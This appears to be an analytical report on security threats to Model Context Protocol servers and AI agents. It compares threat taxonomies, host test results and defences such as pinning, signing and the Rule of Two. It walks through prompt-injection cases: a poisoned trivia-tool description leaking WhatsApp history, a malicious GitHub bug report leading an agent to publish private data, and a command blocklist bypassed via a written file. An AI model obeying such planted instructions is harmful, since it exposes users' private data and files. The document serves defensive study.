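For example, a developer can test that a server rejects expired access tokens by presenting one and checking for a refusal. An attacker with an expired token cannot get past a correctly written check, so confidence is High.

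Logging on one server also passes the first question, since a test can confirm that the server records each call. But if an attack runs through several servers, each server's log records only part of it, and an attacker can exploit this without a bug. The log is still reliable for everything that happens on its own server, so logging rates Medium on the third question.

A filter that removes suspicious instructions from tool output barely passes the first question, because a test can show that it catches known examples. New wording gets past it even when the filter has no bugs. The answer to the third question does not offset this weakness, since the filter can miss text that passes directly through its own server. The answer to the fourth question is yes, and confidence is Low.

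| Tier | Confidence | OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|
| Server | High | Exposed tokens and secrets; growing privileges; weak authentication and authorisation |
| Server | Medium | Tampering with software suppliers; command injection |
| Gateway | Medium | Missing audit records; unauthorised ("shadow") servers |
| Protocol | Low | Tool poisoning; prompt injection; over-sharing of context |

The Medium results at the server tier are perhaps the most instructive. A developer can reliably detect whether anyone has altered a software library since its release by comparing its checksum, a short value computed from its contents, with the expected one. But if an attacker altered the library before its release, the harmful version has the expected checksum. In Krakauer and Schaad's terms, the developer can verify the library's integrity but not its safety.

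The answers to the four questions determine only the confidence level. The tier comes from a separate judgement about who can observe and reach the threat. The paper claims that anyone who applies the questions will arrive at the same tier and confidence level, but analysts may disagree about that judgement and so choose different tiers.

The result also depends on which control the analyst has in mind. To test whether the scheme works beyond OWASP's list, Krakauer and Schaad applied it to an attack that fills the model's context until no useful space remains. They placed limiting the rate of requests to one server at the server tier (High), monitoring the total from all servers at the gateway tier (Medium), and dividing the context's space among servers at the protocol tier (Low, because the protocol has no way to do this). They take this as a sign that the scheme is flexible. I agree, but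 assigning a single tier to each OWASP entry must then hide some of the same variety.

### What the tiers leave out

Krakauer and Schaad go too far in describing their tiers as the only places where anyone can put a control, because they deliberately set aside the host and the client. A host, for instance, can check for changed tool descriptions with ordinary, testable code, although this check cannot detect a description that was malicious from the start.

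Rostamzadeh and colleagues include these missing parts. They divide the system into six layers: the model's provider, the host, the client, the server, the network, and the registries and suppliers that distribute servers. They assign each attack a primary layer, the earliest point at which someone has enough information and authority to prevent it, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if prevention fails. For a rug pull, the primary layer is the registry and the secondary layer is the host.

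The two schemes disagree about tool poisoning. Krakauer and Schaad place it at the protocol tier with Low confidence, whereas Rostamzadeh and colleagues make registries and suppliers primarily responsible. Much of the disagreement comes from their different points of view. The developer of an honest calendar server cannot see the description that a malicious weather server sends to the same host, but a registry can inspect it before anyone installs the weather server. So "protocol tier" means that the server's developer cannot solve the problem, but others can still reduce it.

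Rostamzadeh and colleagues also compared their 49 attacks with 13 existing defences. They judged that 11 of the defences cover tool poisoning and only one covers interception of network messages. They based this on each defence's design and did not measure how many attacks it stopped, so the comparison is better evidence of where developers have focused their efforts than of how well the defences protect anyone.

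### The test on a file-transfer server

In Krakauer and Schaad's file-transfer server, the access checks worked and the origin tags failed, consistent with the scheme's ratings of High for the checks and Low for the tags. Text from different servers still ended up in one context despite attempts to isolate sessions.

Two of the other results are weaker support than Krakauer and Schaad suggest. The team considered masking sensitive fields before they reached the model, but left this out of the finished product because it would have made the server less useful. That is a real drawback, but it does not establish that masking would have failed as a defence. The product also had no gateway controls designed for MCP, since the company left those to its customers. Krakauer and Schaad count this as confirmation that such controls belong outside the server, but it shows only that one company made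 that choice, and the gateway controls themselves were not tested.

Krakauer and Schaad acknowledge that a single case without measurements is weak evidence. They settled the questions before applying them and reported failures as well as successes, which leaves less room for bias. But the High, Medium and Low tiers rest on argument rather than measured failure rates. They say that measuring those rates would require systematic attacks on the controls for each OWASP entry. Their prediction that the tiers would stay the same for other products is also untested.

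### Threats that depend on the combination

A more general objection to assigning threats from a fixed list is that the analyst takes each threat separately and looks for the component at fault, but some threats have no such component. In the Supabase case, a read-only credential would have kept the assistant from posting the tokens in the ticket. If the developer had also connected a server that sends email, the assistant could still have emailed the tokens to the attacker. Reading a database and sending email are both ordinary uses of a tool, so a reviewer who looked at either server alone might find nothing wrong.

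The catalogues partly cover this. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that calls passing through several servers may give poisoned content more ways to enter, and Hou and colleagues have an entry for the abuse of chained tools, though they attribute it to a malicious user. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list attacks that spread through several tools, and credit at most one of the 13 defences with covering them. A reviewer can learn about the problem from such entries, but cannot use them to identify the dangerous combination in a particular installation. Ten servers can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and the user can create new ones by connecting an eleventh server that no reviewer has considered alongside the rest.

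## Whether a server's account of itself can be trusted

A reviewer judging a new server usually starts with the name, version number and tool descriptions written by its maker. Four questions about this material are easy to confuse.

1. Identity: does the server come from the company or person whose name it carries?
2. Accuracy: do the tools do what their descriptions state, and nothing else?
3. Safety to read: could a description lead the model to do something the user did not ask for?
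4. Change: is this still the server that the user or organisation approved?

Who runs a server, whether its descriptions are accurate, whether they are harmless and whether they will change are separate questions. A calendar company could run a server under its own name with accurate, harmless descriptions, then replace them a week later. Another server could describe its calendar tool accurately but include an instruction about the user's email in the same description.

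### Harm from a tool the agent never used

The best-known demonstration of an unsafe description is *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs. Its researchers connected an agent to two servers. One was trusted and could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a single trivia tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the second time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions about WhatsApp. The agent followed them and sent the user's message, along with any chat history in its context, to a number the researchers had chosen.

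The agent never called the trivia tool, so a sandbox around the researchers' server would have made no difference. The host did ask the user to approve the WhatsApp message, but the dialog showed only the start of the text, and the stolen history was out of view to the right. The NSA describes the theft as happening without the user's notice or approval. That is not quite right, since the user approved a message that she could not easily see in full. (What such an approval is worth is a separate question about consent.)

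Trail of Bits found the same weakness in its own tests, which included the Claude Desktop application. One tool's description changed the commands the agent wrote for other tools, and those commands gave everyone on the machine access to the user's home folder.

Neither company reported how often its attack failed. Invariant Labs also tried the WhatsApp attack without a hostile server, by sending the user a message that contained the instructions. This took more work but still leaked the user's contacts. The researchers suggest that training may lead models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, which would make hostile text more dangerous in a description.

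### How hosts handle a poisoned description

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* reports a comparison of seven hosts that Charoes Huang and colleagues made in November 2025. They built a server with four poisoned tools, each meant to cause a different harm: reading private files, recording the user's activity, showing a deceptive link, or running a script from the internet. In the standard test, they made an innocent request, such as adding two numbers, and graded the outcome "safe" if the attack failed, "partial" if it went ahead with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected.

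| Host | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |
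| Total | | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that the host matters more than the model, because the same model gave different results in different hosts. Their list of models does not support this well. Only three hosts used Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, and those three had identical totals, although each fell short on a different attack. Cursor did worst, but it also ran a different mix of models, so either the host or the models could be responsible.

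Some of the grades also need careful interpretation. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from the deceptive link because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that no link could appear. Cursor and Cline ran the internet script when explicitly instructed to, which is a weaker test of whether a description alone can mislead an agent. Each grade is a single verdict with no success rate, and the makers may have changed their products since.

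A firmer finding is that five of the seven hosts accepted tool descriptions without any automatic check. The other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had partial checks. Claude Desktop was one of the five, and its good results came from the model's refusals. A user of such a host has little protection if the model misjudges a description.

### How common poisoned descriptions are

Researchers who have searched public servers for poisoned descriptions report anything from none at all to more than a tenth of servers.

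*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports the lowest figure, based on a study of the official MCP registry, a public list where anyone can publish a server. The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched their tool descriptions for wording typical of published attacks and found none. From this, Kraishan calculates that such overt poisoning affects at most 0.027% of servers.

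That limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories and had none to search in the rest. Counting only those 4,238 raises the limit to about 0.09%, which is still tiny. Kraishan also acknowledges that the scanner would have missed disguised wording.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a much higher figure for running servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Its July 2026 audit flagged tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers, or 11%. According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, which falls between the other two figures.

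The studies covered different servers and used different detectors, and detectors are often wrong. When Kraishan checked 42 of the scanner's warnings about another flaw, command injection, only 7 were correct, so the 47 flagged servers may include false alarms. Copies of the well-known demonstrations seem to be rare in the official registry, but the studies do not establish how many servers have subtler instructions in their descriptions. Carelessness is much more common. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of the scanned servers were open to the network without proper protection.

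### The Postmark package

The clearest real case of a malicious MCP server is postmark-mcp, a package someone uploaded in September 2025 to npm, a public store of JavaScript code. The package let an AI assistant send email through a service called Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. The early versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. The attack did not use a poisoned description.

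Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, says developers relied on the tool every day and downloaded it 1,500 times a week. It guesses that about 300 organisations were using it. Other reports suggest a smaller and much quicker operation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads. If those dates are right, the package had only two days to earn a reputation, and users were mostly trusting Postmark's name.

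The package misrepresented its identity from the start and its behavior from version 1.0.16. Koi reports that the attacker added one line of code and changed nothing else, so reading the tool descriptions carefully would not have revealed the problem. Monitoring the agent would not have helped either, because the agent made an ordinary request to send an email and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. The attacker later deleted the package from npm, but it stayed on computers that already had it, so users had to uninstall it themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

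### Two tools with the same name

A host may confuse two tools even when every server is what its maker claims, because different servers can use the same tool name. If a calendar server and a hostile server both offer a tool called `create_event`, a host that looks up tools by name alone may send the user's appointment to the hostile server. The NSA reports that some agent software automatically searches public registries or local code for a tool with the right name, which has allowed attackers to get their own code loaded.

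The term "shadowing" has been used for different attacks. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-server shadowing" for overlapping definitions that lead an agent to call the attacker's tool instead of the trusted one. Invariant Labs used "shadowing" for its WhatsApp attack, where the call went to the correct server with the wrong contents. Prefixing tool names with a connection identifier prevents name collisions, but it would not stop the WhatsApp attack, which didn't depend on confusing two names. Nor does a prefix help if the model picks the wrong tool because that tool's description looks more suitable.

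### How often servers change

Many changes to a server are routine, so a host that treated every change as suspicious would often be wrong. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their registry description, their packages or the web address where they run, and 40.6% had changed while their identifiers stayed the same, which Kraishan calls a "silent" change. The term sounds too sinister, because most of the servers with silent changes had simply rewritten their descriptions.

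A more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) had kept the same registry name but moved to a different web domain. Kraishan expects most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found less change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. The two results are compatible because Kraishan looked only at servers with several versions, while Bharti followed all servers.

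Both studies measured the registry's description of each server, which is limited to 100 characters. The model reads the separate descriptions of individual tools. The registry does not store those, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool's description has changed since a user approved it.

### What each defence establishes

A host can pin a server's tool descriptions by recording them when it first connects and comparing them on every later connection. Security engineers call this trust on first use. Trail of Bits built it into a wrapper that sits between any host and any server, described in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). If a description changes, the user has to approve the new one. Without such an addition, users may not learn of the change, since *MCP-38* reported in March 2026 that clients did not alert them when a tool's definition changed.

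Pinning cannot detect a description that was malicious from the start, so the wrapper also scans descriptions for injected instructions. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* also uses "pinning" to mean recording a server's certificate or cryptographic fingerprint. This confirms that the host has reached the same server, but not that the server's tools are unchanged.

Users can also pin a server's code. Kraishan recommends recording a package's cryptographic hash and a remote server's web domain. But a remote server's code runs on its maker's machines, where the user cannot check it.

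**Signed definitions.** A maker can sign a tool's definition with a secret key, and a host can check the signature with the matching public key. In 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed ETDI, an extension to MCP that adds such signatures. A valid signature proves that the key's holder approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. Unlike a pin, a signature works on first contact and lets a host recognise a genuine update.

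A signature shows who signed a tool description and that it has not changed since, but a malicious author can sign a description too. The host must also know which key belongs to which company, or an impostor can sign with their own key. The NSA recommends signing MCP messages as well, with expiry times so that an attacker cannot resend old ones. This protects a message on its way to the host but does not show that its contents are true.

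**Attested admission.** In May 2026 a more elaborate scheme appeared, in which an organisation decides in advance which servers its agents may use. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes that each server publish a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document gives the server's identity, its publisher and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before calling any tool, the host checks that:

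- the signature is valid and comes from a key on the organisation's own list;
- the key has not expired, and its owner may vouch for that class of data;
- the class is high enough for the task;
- the document, if it names particular web addresses, covers the one the host is using.

The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses all others, even if the server offers them.

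Metere compares attestation with two existing checks. TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, confirms that the host has reached the intended address, and OAuth confirms that the user may use the server. Attestation adds a third check, that someone the organisation trusts has accepted the server as a source of tools.

In Metere's tests, the host rejected all 27,025 unapproved tool names and all 14,378 forged documents that a language model had generated. The host accepts only exact names and valid signatures, and the model did not have a key, so these rejections were to be expected. The tests were still useful because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to the server's address.

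The scheme's main example supports the list of permitted tools better than it supports attestation. Metere, whose company makes the software, wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail server safely. Google publishes no attestation document for the server, so the host skips that check and relies on settings that the organisation has signed itself. The list of permitted tools prevents the agent from deleting the user's mail, and any host could have such a list without a new standard.

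Metere leaves it to other defences to handle an admitted server that misuses its permitted tools or later changes its tools. The signed document does not contain the tool descriptions, so it stays valid when they change.

**Registries.** A registry could check a publisher's identity and record changes on behalf of all users. The official registry is already too big for people to read every entry closely, with 49,562 records on 24 October 2026 according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). Kraishan wants the registry to store tool definitions with each version and to require fresh consent from users when a server moves to another domain. Popularity is a poor substitute for such checks, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of flaws in its code.

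Bharti examined which registry entries a security team should recheck. A team that rechecked only the 5% of entries that had changed most often before would catch about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed, but few servers have any history of such changes. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever the hash of its description changes, and rechecking the whole registry from time to time.

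*SMCP* goes further and proposes a registry with verified identities for users, agents, tools and servers. It supports the proposal with worked examples but does not measure how many attacks the design would stop.

**Testing behaviour.** *ProbeID* (2026) compares a tool's answers to test requests with the answers it gave when the host accepted it, whereas the defences above examine names, keys, text or code. In simulated rug pulls, this comparison reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. However, it refused only three of seven changes on the registry's side. Honest tools also give different answers over time, as a weather tool should, so a strict test would reject many of them.

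The two cases from 2025 show how differently these defences would probably have performed:

| Defence | WhatsApp demonstration | Postmark package |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned descriptions | Flags the new description | Finds no change |
| Pinned package version | Finds no change, because the same code supplied both descriptions | Keeps the user on a clean version, if that is the one pinned |
| Signed definitions | Accepts both descriptions if the attacker signed them | Exposes the impostor only if the host knows Postmark's real key |
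| Attested admission | Excludes the server unless a trusted signer vouched for it | Hard to apply, because the package ran locally and had no web address |
| Behaviour tests | Finds no change in the trivia tool's answers | Finds no change, because emails still went out normally |

Metere's proposal included a way to deliver the signed document in MCP's opening exchange, without a web address. Revision 2026-07-28 has since removed that exchange.

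### What MCP's maintainers have left open

The MCP project has a Security Interest Group, led by two Anthropic employees, which catalogues threats and reviews proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, lists Metere's proposal as a draft. It also lists four open topics, none of which had anyone in charge:

- Change after approval: whether a change to a server's tools is just a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event.
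- Supply chain: whether the protocol, the registry or a separate standard should protect the integrity of packages.
- Tool identity across servers, which is the issue behind name collisions.
- Capability declarations: whether they are hints or contracts.

A server might declare that a tool only reads data. If the declaration is a hint, a host can show it to the user but cannot safely relax a check because of it. If it is a contract, someone has to test whether the tool complies, and a false declaration must have consequences.

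Revision 2026-07-28, released six weeks after the charter, did not make servers' declarations binding. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the registry's August records, so those records could not be used to check whether a definition had changed.

An organisation can enforce a server's read-only promise without waiting for these decisions, because a read-only access token limits the server to reading data, whatever the server has declared.

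## When tools that are acceptable alone become unsafe together

A read-only token stops a server from changing the records it reads, but the agent can still send those records elsewhere through another server, because it has the combined authority of all its servers. If one server can read documents and another can send email, the agent can do both. Everything the servers return also enters the agent's context, where it can influence anything the agent does later. The threat is harm that requires at least two tools, each acceptable alone, and an agent that carries data or instructions from one to the other.

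### Counting the flows nobody reviewed

Suppose a company's security team reviews five servers, one at a time. Each server reads two sources and writes to one destination.

| Server | Reads | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Events; notes in invitations | Invitations |
| Email | Inbox; attachments | Outgoing email |
| Code | Private code; public bug reports | A public repository |
| Files | Private documents; downloads | A local folder |
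| Travel | Fares; hotel reviews | Booking requests |

In each review, the team considers two flows, one from each of the server's two sources to its destination, so the five reviews cover 10 flows. An agent connected to all five servers can move information from any of the 10 sources to any of the 5 destinations. That makes 50 possible flows, 40 of which the team has never considered.

Separate reviews cover a smaller share of the flows as servers are added. With *n* servers like these, they cover 2*n* of 2*n*² flows, or one in *n*. A sixth server would add 22 flows, and its own review would cover two of them.

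The count of 40 flows measures how much the team has left unexamined, not how much danger there is. Many of the flows are harmless, and some are the reason for connecting the servers, such as the travel server getting dates from the calendar. Others could leak private documents to a public repository. A flow can also let outside text influence what the agent does. If hotel reviews can reach the local folder, a stranger's review may affect which files the agent overwrites.

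The count also holds only if the host puts everything into one context. Running each server in a separate conversation would bring the count back to 10, but the host could no longer plan a holiday around the user's calendar.

### Secure parts and an insecure whole

Computer scientists studied this problem decades before MCP. Daryl McCullough addressed it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), when military systems had to handle secret and public information on the same machine. Under one definition, such a system was secure if a person who saw only its public messages could never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, describes two systems that each meet this definition but fail it when connected.

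System A counts the secret messages that go in and out. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then whether the count was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A can also send secret messages at any time, and one of those could explain an odd count. System B does the same, except that it waits to receive "stop" instead of announcing it.

When the two systems are connected, each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both systems count every message that passes between them. If no secret message arrives from outside, the counts match and the announcements agree. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", an onlooker can tell that at least one secret message came from outside, which neither system would have revealed alone.

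McCullough's answer was a stricter property called restrictiveness, which roughly requires that a secret input not change anything in the system that affects its later public behaviour. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) showed that if each system has this property, the combined system has it too. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved that a related property, noninterference, still holds when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. Agents create a lot of feedback, because the result from one server shapes the next request to another.

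These theorems offer little direct help with a language model, because nobody has proved one to be restrictive. Brackin and colleagues also describe an older rule, from the Bell–LaPadula model, for programs that nobody has verified. Such a program may read only material at or below its own security level and write only to places at or above it. An agent cleared to read private documents therefore may not write to a public repository at all. The rule is crude and would make many agents useless, but it does not depend on the language model's judgement.

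*Robust Composition* (2006), Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, addresses the wider problem of separately written programs that interfere with each other when combined. It distinguishes permission, which is direct access to something, from authority, which is the ability to cause effects, including through other programs.

In one of Miller's examples, Alice wants Bob to use Carol's services for a limited time. She gives Bob an intermediary that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. A security officer's list of everyone with permission to access Carol will not include Bob, even though he can affect her. Nobody is malicious or careless, and Alice has followed good practice.

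A list of MCP access tokens can mislead in the same way. The travel company has no token for the user's calendar, but it supplies text to a model that does, so it may have some authority over the calendar. Blockchain Commons' *Least Necessary* concludes that a rule of least privilege, which considers the permissions granted to each user, should become a rule of least authority, which also considers what the user can reach through other programs.

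Miller also points out that two nearly separate groups of programs can interact only through the programs that bridge them, and only in ways those programs allow. This is reassuring when the bridge is Alice's intermediary, a few lines of code that she can understand. It is less reassuring in MCP, where the bridge is a language model and strangers write some of its input.

### The lethal trifecta

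Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces the risk of data theft to three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control;
- a way to send data out.

If an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can use that content to instruct it to fetch private data and send it away. The attack needs all three conditions, because the attacker must have data to steal, a way to instruct the agent and a way to get the data out.

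Access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out are all common. An email tool may provide all three, because the inbox contains both private messages and text from strangers, and the tool can send replies. Data can also leave in less obvious ways, such as through a request to a website, an image that loads from the attacker's address or a link for the user to click.

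Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to several Microsoft, Google and Slack products. The makers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. That remedy depends on one company controlling the whole product. Willison argues that when users combine MCP servers from different makers, no vendor can protect them this way, and the only safe course is to avoid the combination.

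He is equally doubtful, with good reason, about filters sold as catching 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures would probably do better.

### The GitHub case

GitHub's official MCP server had all three capabilities. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on a user with several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could file a bug report. The researchers filed a report containing instructions for an AI agent. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open reports. The agent found the instructions, read the private repositories and published information from them in a proposed change to the public one. The leak included details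 of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's own account, so the agent could reach the private repositories as well as the public one. The researchers had no bug in the server to exploit. In the example of the five servers, the flow from private code to a public repository is one of the 10 that the security team did consider. A careful review of this server alone could therefore have found the danger, if the reviewer had asked what its tools could do in sequence.

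Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching its server. GitHub can still reduce it, and in August 2025 it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for exposed credentials, which blocks one common route for theft (GitHub, 2025). The scanner would probably have missed this leak, because a salary and a plan to move abroad are not credentials.

The researchers ran the demonstration on repositories they had set up, and they give no success rate. It also worked only if the user approved the agent's calls or had told Claude Desktop to stop asking. Still, it shows that neither a trustworthy server nor a safety-trained model was enough.

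### Deletion, a harm without theft

Suppose an attacker wants to destroy a user's files rather than read them. The attack requires the agent to read the attacker's text and have a tool that can delete files. It does not require private data in the agent's context or a way to send data out, so only one part of the trifecta is present. A user who kept the three capabilities apart could still lose every file in a folder.

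The ability to delete files may itself come from a combination of tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The command tool blocks a list of dangerous commands, but it doesn't check the contents of any file that a command runs. A person who can use both tools can therefore delete files by writing a blocked command to a file and running that file. A better safeguard is to restrict which files the command tool's process can access, because the restriction applies however the command arrives.

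*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) outlines two related attacks that use a message in a shared chat channel to give the agent instructions. An agent with a tool that runs commands could give the attacker remote control of the computer. An agent with a tool that writes files could alter a startup file so that the attacker's software runs repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues leave measuring these attacks to future work.

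Willison's claim concerns data theft, so these cases do not refute it. An agent that lacks one of the three capabilities is protected against this kind of theft, but any agent that reads a stranger's text may still misuse any other tool it has.

### How common the ingredients are

Zhao and colleagues also counted how many public servers offer tools that could help an attacker steal data. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two hosting platforms and one open list. A language model labelled each tool that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, and three reviewers checked the labels. The researchers then ran the tools in a real host to see whether they worked as described.

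| Capability | Tools | Servers with at least one such tool |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

In total, 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one of the capabilities. Zhao and colleagues call these tools exploitable, but most are ordinary tools for fetching a page, opening a file or sending a message. Only two servers had all three capabilities, so a reviewer who checked servers one by one for the trifecta would have flagged those two and passed the other 1,358. Yet there are about 1.9 million ways to choose one server from each of the three groups, and nearly all of them combine only servers that would have passed.

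The count is probably too low, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily obtain, and others would not run.

To test whether such combinations work in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, mostly from popular servers. Nine chains drew on different servers and one on a single server. A user of the code editor Cursor asked the agent to fetch content containing the attacker's instructions, and the researchers checked whether private data reached the attacker. They tried each chain ten times, with Cursor set to run tools without asking the user.

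The headline result is that nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but this counts a chain that worked once in ten attempts the same as one that worked eight times. Of the 100 attempts, 36 succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is harder to mislead when the tools are so unrelated. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

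They then took one common chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, and tried it with different models in up to five hosts. They wrote the attack in three styles and tried each style five times. Added up over hosts and styles, the results differ greatly by model:

| Model | Successful attacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
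| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |

Two models in the table resisted completely, although the protocol was the same in every row. This doesn't fit well with the explanation from Zhao and colleagues, who deny that the cause lies in models and trace the problem to two gaps in MCP: it does not keep outside text apart from decisions about tools, and it does not enforce least privilege. The model largely determines whether an attacker can mislead it, and the gaps in MCP determine how much harm it can do once misled.

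The host also had some influence. Nine of the 12 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 came from only 15 attempts in one host, the coding agent Codex.

The zero success rates are encouraging, but they do not show that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are immune. If the attempts were independent, 75 failed attacks in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The researchers also used fixed attacks, whereas a determined attacker would adapt. Newer models have since overtaken all the tested ones, so the individual rates are weak evidence about the hosts people use in late 2026.

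### Chains inside a single server

Zha and colleagues searched a much larger collection of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, gathered between April and July 2025. They looked for flaws, including those that arise only when someone uses several tools in sequence. Ordinary code scanners trace calls between functions, so they cannot find a link between a tool that writes a file and a tool that later runs it. Neither tool calls the other, and the model or user chooses the order.

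Their program, SCAN-MCP, adds the missing links in four steps:

1. It finds the code behind each tool and has a language model identify where data enters and what sensitive operations the tool performs.
2. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, it asks the model whether the first could supply something the second uses, such as a file, or create a condition the second needs.
3. It joins the pairs into a graph and keeps paths of up to four tools that lead from untrusted input to a sensitive operation.
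4. It writes a test for each remaining path and states what effect the test should have.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved several tools. The researchers did not test most of these reports. They took a sample of 100 servers, tested all 150 reports from it in an isolated environment, and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved several tools. Those 19 came from nine servers.

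For each of those chains, they also ran the final tool alone, with the same starting conditions and privileges. The harmful effect appeared in none of the 19 cases. Because the comparison removed only the other tools, this is unusually direct evidence that the combination caused the effect.

One confirmed chain involved a server that controls a web browser. The agent opened the attacker's website, clicked a button to choose a file and uploaded a private file from the user's computer. Each step is a normal use of a browser. The maker of a widely used browser server first told the researchers that the problem was outside its security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handled uploads. This suggests that makers find it hard to decide whether a flaw is theirs when no single tool is at fault.

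The 31% figure is the share of SCAN-MCP's reports that involve several tools, which depends on what the program is good at finding. It does not estimate the share of servers with flaws that span tools. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 30.9% of the reports of chains across the whole collection, but none of the chains in the tested sample. The study covers only chains within one server, so it leaves out the 40 flows between servers in the earlier example.

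### Limiting what an agent may hold at once

If dangerous combinations are the problem, one response is to forbid them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's trifecta and proposes that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

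An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages email. Its developer can let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each of these restrictions prevents a malicious message from causing the assistant to leak mail to an attacker.

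The phrase "change state" extends the rule to deletion, which the trifecta leaves out. Whether the rule prevents a deletion depends on what counts as sensitive. A folder of holiday photographs may contain nothing private, so a developer might let an agent read strangers' messages and delete files in that folder. If "sensitive" means only private, the agent has just two of the rule's properties. The user could still lose the photographs, so "sensitive" has to include anything the user would mind losing.

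If a property is truly absent, the protection holds whatever the model does, which is a much stronger guarantee than a filter offers. However, it covers only the most serious results of prompt injection. Meta warns that an agent that follows the rule can still give the user false information, make mistakes or hold too many privileges, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it.

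Invariant Labs proposed a narrower limit after the GitHub case, under which an agent may use only one repository per session. A session here means one conversation with the agent, which the host can track, not the protocol sessions that MCP has dropped. With this limit, the agent could have read the malicious bug report but not the private repositories. However, the limit applies only to GitHub's tools, so an agent that could also read the user's emails could still publish them in the public repository.

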